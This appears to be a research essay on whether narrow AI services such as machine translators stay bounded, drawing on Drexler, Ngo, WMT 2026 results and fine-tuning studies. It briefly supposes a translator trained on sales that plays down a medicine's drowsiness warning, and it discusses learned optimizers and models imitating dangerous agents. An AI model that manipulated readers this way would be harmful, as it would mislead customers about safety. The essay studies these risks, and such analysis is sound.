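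Drexler also pointed to research on Google's translation networks, which found that sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations whatever their language. He took this as a sign that the networks represent meaning largely independently of language. That supports his view that translators can use broad knowledge. However, such a representation is just as useful for answering questions or writing arguments, so a network that has one already has part of what other tasks require.

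Turning text into text offers less protection than it might seem to, since a chatbot does the same. The claim that each translation job ends once the text is produced is stronger, and it holds well for a sentence typed into a website. It becomes weaker when developers train the next version on users' corrections, because the current version's output then affects the next one.

What the developers measure matters even more, because a translator is bounded in the sense relevant to safety only if it is scored on the text itself. An online shop might train its translator on sales. If an English medicine label says that the medicine may cause drowsiness, the shop sells more when the German version makes this sound rarer than it is. Each job still begins and ends with a text, and all the computation still goes into producing the translation, but the score now depends on what customers do. Drexler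 similarly argued that optimizing advice-giving systems for results favours manipulating the client's decisions.

### Objections to separate services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo accepted that developers can train many services to be naturally bounded and focused only on the current job, but doubted that a collection of them could compete with a single general agent. Making each service more powerful also makes it harder to keep safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into a competitive system.

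Ngo gave three reasons why general systems might outcompete separate services. First, many tasks don't divide into parts that separate services can handle. To write the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it while writing, and it's hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Second, training a whole system at once tends to work better than connecting parts through human-designed interfaces. Third, humans use much the same abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to build them into one system, especially if it can also learn new tasks quickly.

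Translation illustrates this last point well. Knowing that trophies go into suitcases also helps a system summarize a story, answer questions about it or control a household robot. A company that has paid for this knowledge once has little reason to pay for it again in a separate translator.

Another objection is that the system coordinating the services would need broad knowledge and possibly very long episodes to carry out complicated plans, so Ngo was much less sure that it would stay bounded. Companies would also want to take people out of the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company may let the system make the decisions too, with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

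Later developments in translation have supported Ngo's argument about shared abilities. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his account described AI well, because developers can use further training and instructions to give a general model a limited role, with a focus he called flawed but bounded. But he didn't find language models reassuring, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent, and because he now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

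Using a language model as the translator changes what the translation example can show. Drexler's original translator contained a great deal of knowledge but had learned to use it only for translation. A language model assigned to translate has learned many other tasks as well, so its focus on translation depends on how reliably it keeps to that assignment.

### How translation works in 2026

The best-known public test of translation systems is a shared task at the annual WMT conference, in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. Its stated aim is to test systems across a wide range of languages, subjects, genres and media, with people judging the results (WMT, 2026).

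*In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in the 2026 evaluation marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them as major. Machine translation is therefore not a solved problem. But the annotators didn't record the type of each error, so we can't tell how many came from a lack of knowledge about the world and how many were something else, such as a clumsy choice of words.

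*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) compares a specialized translation model, Lumen, with general ones. The systems had to translate and follow an instruction, such as a request for a formal tone. The Lumen team itself scored translation and instruction-following together on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives each system's average.

| System | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 4.63 |
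| Qwen3.7-Max, reasoning before it answers | General model | 4.63 |
| Lumen | Translation model with 14 billion weights | 4.60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | General model | 4.59 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, answering directly | General model | 4.40 |

A modestly sized specialized model can evidently keep up with leading general ones, which supports Drexler's expectation that efficiency pushes developers toward focused systems. The difference between the two versions of Qwen3.7-Max suggests that extra computation at the time of use also helps. Lumen and the general models differed more in how well they followed instructions than in translation quality. Lumen's lowest quality scores were for translating English into Northern Sámi and Ladin, languages with few written texts to learn from.

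*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the entries, and also put Lumen and GPT-5.5 near the top. Human translators who worked from scratch were in the middle, with an average rank of 13.3. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3. Bar-Hillel had recommended this division of labour in 1960. However, an automated judge may favour translations that stay close to the original's structure, as corrected machine output does, over the freer translations of people who work from scratch.

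Several entries include a search that their designers built. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that has language models translate a text and then translate it again to improve it. It also prompts a model to pick the better of two candidate translations. Generating candidates and choosing among them by a standard is optimization by almost any definition, but the designers wrote the procedure and anyone can read it. The systems that He and colleagues tested also used a search written by designers, on a smaller scale. This was *beam search*, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the five most probable.

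Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, shows that we can infer little about how a system works from the fact that it translates. One entry translates from Northern Sámi with dictionaries and hand-written rules. Others are fine-tuned language models, and several are teams of AI agents that divide a document among themselves or check each other's work. The rule-based system contains no learned optimizer. Whether the others contain one depends on what their language models learned before they were used for translation.

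### A narrow service with a broad training history

Google Translate has used Gemini, Google's family of general models, for some of its translations since December 2025. In February 2026, users found that it sometimes answered questions in a text instead of translating them. Other abilities of general models can interfere with translation too. The WMT programme lists a set of test cases for systems that refuse to translate a text, add material to it or make things up.

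Suppose a developer trains a model on ten trillion words of general text and then on ten billion words of translations, so that translation makes up 0.1% of its training. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, the number of instances that need different solutions would have to include those in the other 99.9%, such as arithmetic, chess games, computer programs and arguments. If instance variation or task diversity can produce learned optimizers, the general training had far more opportunity to produce one than the translation training.

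One might hope that the final stage of training overrides the earlier ones. Research on *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model, offers some evidence about this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the texts:

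$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity in the network's middle layer at position $j$ in the text, and they used the first five positions.

This difference was full of references to cakes, which would have been absent if fine-tuning on baking had affected only how the model handles baking. When the researchers amplified the difference while the model answered ordinary requests, its answers turned into baking instructions. They also had another language model investigate what each model's fine-tuning had been about. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had access to these differences and five exchanges with the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 exchanges but no access to the differences.

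Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to narrow fine-tuning material. Every example has the same theme, so a model can reduce its error by keeping that theme active all the time. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning material but made two of the three models tested better on ordinary text. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and broad fine-tuning for chat left few or none.

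A narrow final stage can therefore affect a whole network without making the network narrow. The cake models could still answer ordinary chat requests. Minder and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has instead of creating new ones. None of the 33 models was a translator, and translation might leave a fainter trace, because translated texts cover every subject and have only translation in common.

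There is a good case for judging narrowness over the whole training history when the question is what a network may contain. Gradient descent shapes the weights from the first update on, without separating the procedures that belong to the network's final task from the rest. A developer who calls a system a translator is describing only its last stage of training, or perhaps only its instructions.

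A model's training history can mislead in the other direction too. A developer could have a large general model translate millions of texts, then train a small new network only on those translations. One WMT entry, from the Russian company Yandex, adapts a model with 235 billion weights to translation and uses it to train one with 8 billion. If the small network started from scratch, its own training history would be as narrow as the task, however general its teacher was. Even so, training data can carry more than is apparent, as when one of the 33 models acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

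The harm a service can do depends more on what it is connected to now than on how it was trained. A general model that receives one paragraph, returns one paragraph and keeps no memory can't do much with its abilities beyond translation. If the same model translates a company's correspondence and can open files and send messages to do so, those other abilities become relevant. Narrow access limits what a network can affect, but it isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

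### What translation could lead a network to optimize

Suppose a network learned only from translations, with no general training before it. The need to choose consistent terms for a long document might still favour a learned optimizer. The German words *Vertrag* and *Abkommen* can both mean "agreement", but if a legal text uses them for different things, the English version needs two different words. The table gives invented scores for how well each English word fits.

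| German term | "Agreement" | "Treaty" | "Accord" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertrag* | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *Abkommen* | 6 | 2 | 3 |

If *Vertrag* appears first and a translator gives it the best word, "agreement", the best word left for *Abkommen* is "accord", for a total of 8. Translating *Vertrag* as "treaty" leaves "agreement" for *Abkommen* and gives a total of 10. With ten terms and three candidates for each, there are 59,049 combinations. A network that compared combinations like these would be a data-fitting optimizer, since its objective would concern only the document it was translating.

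Research on terminology measures how well systems do this but not how they do it. The main finding of the 2026 report on WMT's terminology task is that finding the terms is harder than using them. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) summarizes a contest on scientific texts in English and Turkish. A fine-tuned model with four billion parameters did better than GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations using a glossary, but all the models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

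Mechanisms much simpler than a search could explain the successes. An induction head can copy the word that the translation used last time, which keeps terms consistent without weighing alternatives. A model that recognizes a document as a contract might simply retrieve a stored set of legal terms.

Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by changing only a later sentence and checking whether an earlier word choice changes, since a translation network usually receives the whole source text before it produces the first word. If removing *Abkommen* from page three changed "treaty" to "agreement" on page one, the network would be taking the whole set of terms into account. That wouldn't show a search, because the network might have learned from many legal texts that the two German words often appear together and how translators handle them. To show a search, researchers would also have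 to find the competing combinations inside the network, as they found competing routes in the Sokoban network.

A network might also learn to model writers. Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, observed that translating a novel well takes imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and culture. Intentions matter in shorter texts too. If a diplomat is deliberately vague in writing that a government "would not stand in the way" of a plan, a translator who writes that the government supports the plan has made a serious mistake.

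The translator can treat this as an inference from the text to the writer's aim:

$$P(\text{aim} \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{text} \mid \text{aim}) \, P(\text{aim})$$

Suppose 70% of such letters are written to avoid a commitment and 30% to make one. If writers in the first group use a phrase like this 60% of the time, and those in the second 10% of the time, the chance that the vagueness is deliberate is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.03), or about 93%, so the translator should keep the phrase vague.

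In this example, the diplomat chooses words for their effect. The translator only has to work out the intended effect, and a single calculation is enough for that. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could reuse its model of people's goals to choose its own actions, but this remains a conjecture for machine translators too.

Training on translations does not reward a network for taking that further step, as long as its score depends on the text and not on how readers respond. This argument does not cover translation systems that learn from sales or users' reactions, or a general model that had learned to act as an agent before it was used for translation. If researchers ever find a world-directed optimizer inside a translation service, the earlier training will be the first place to look for its origin.
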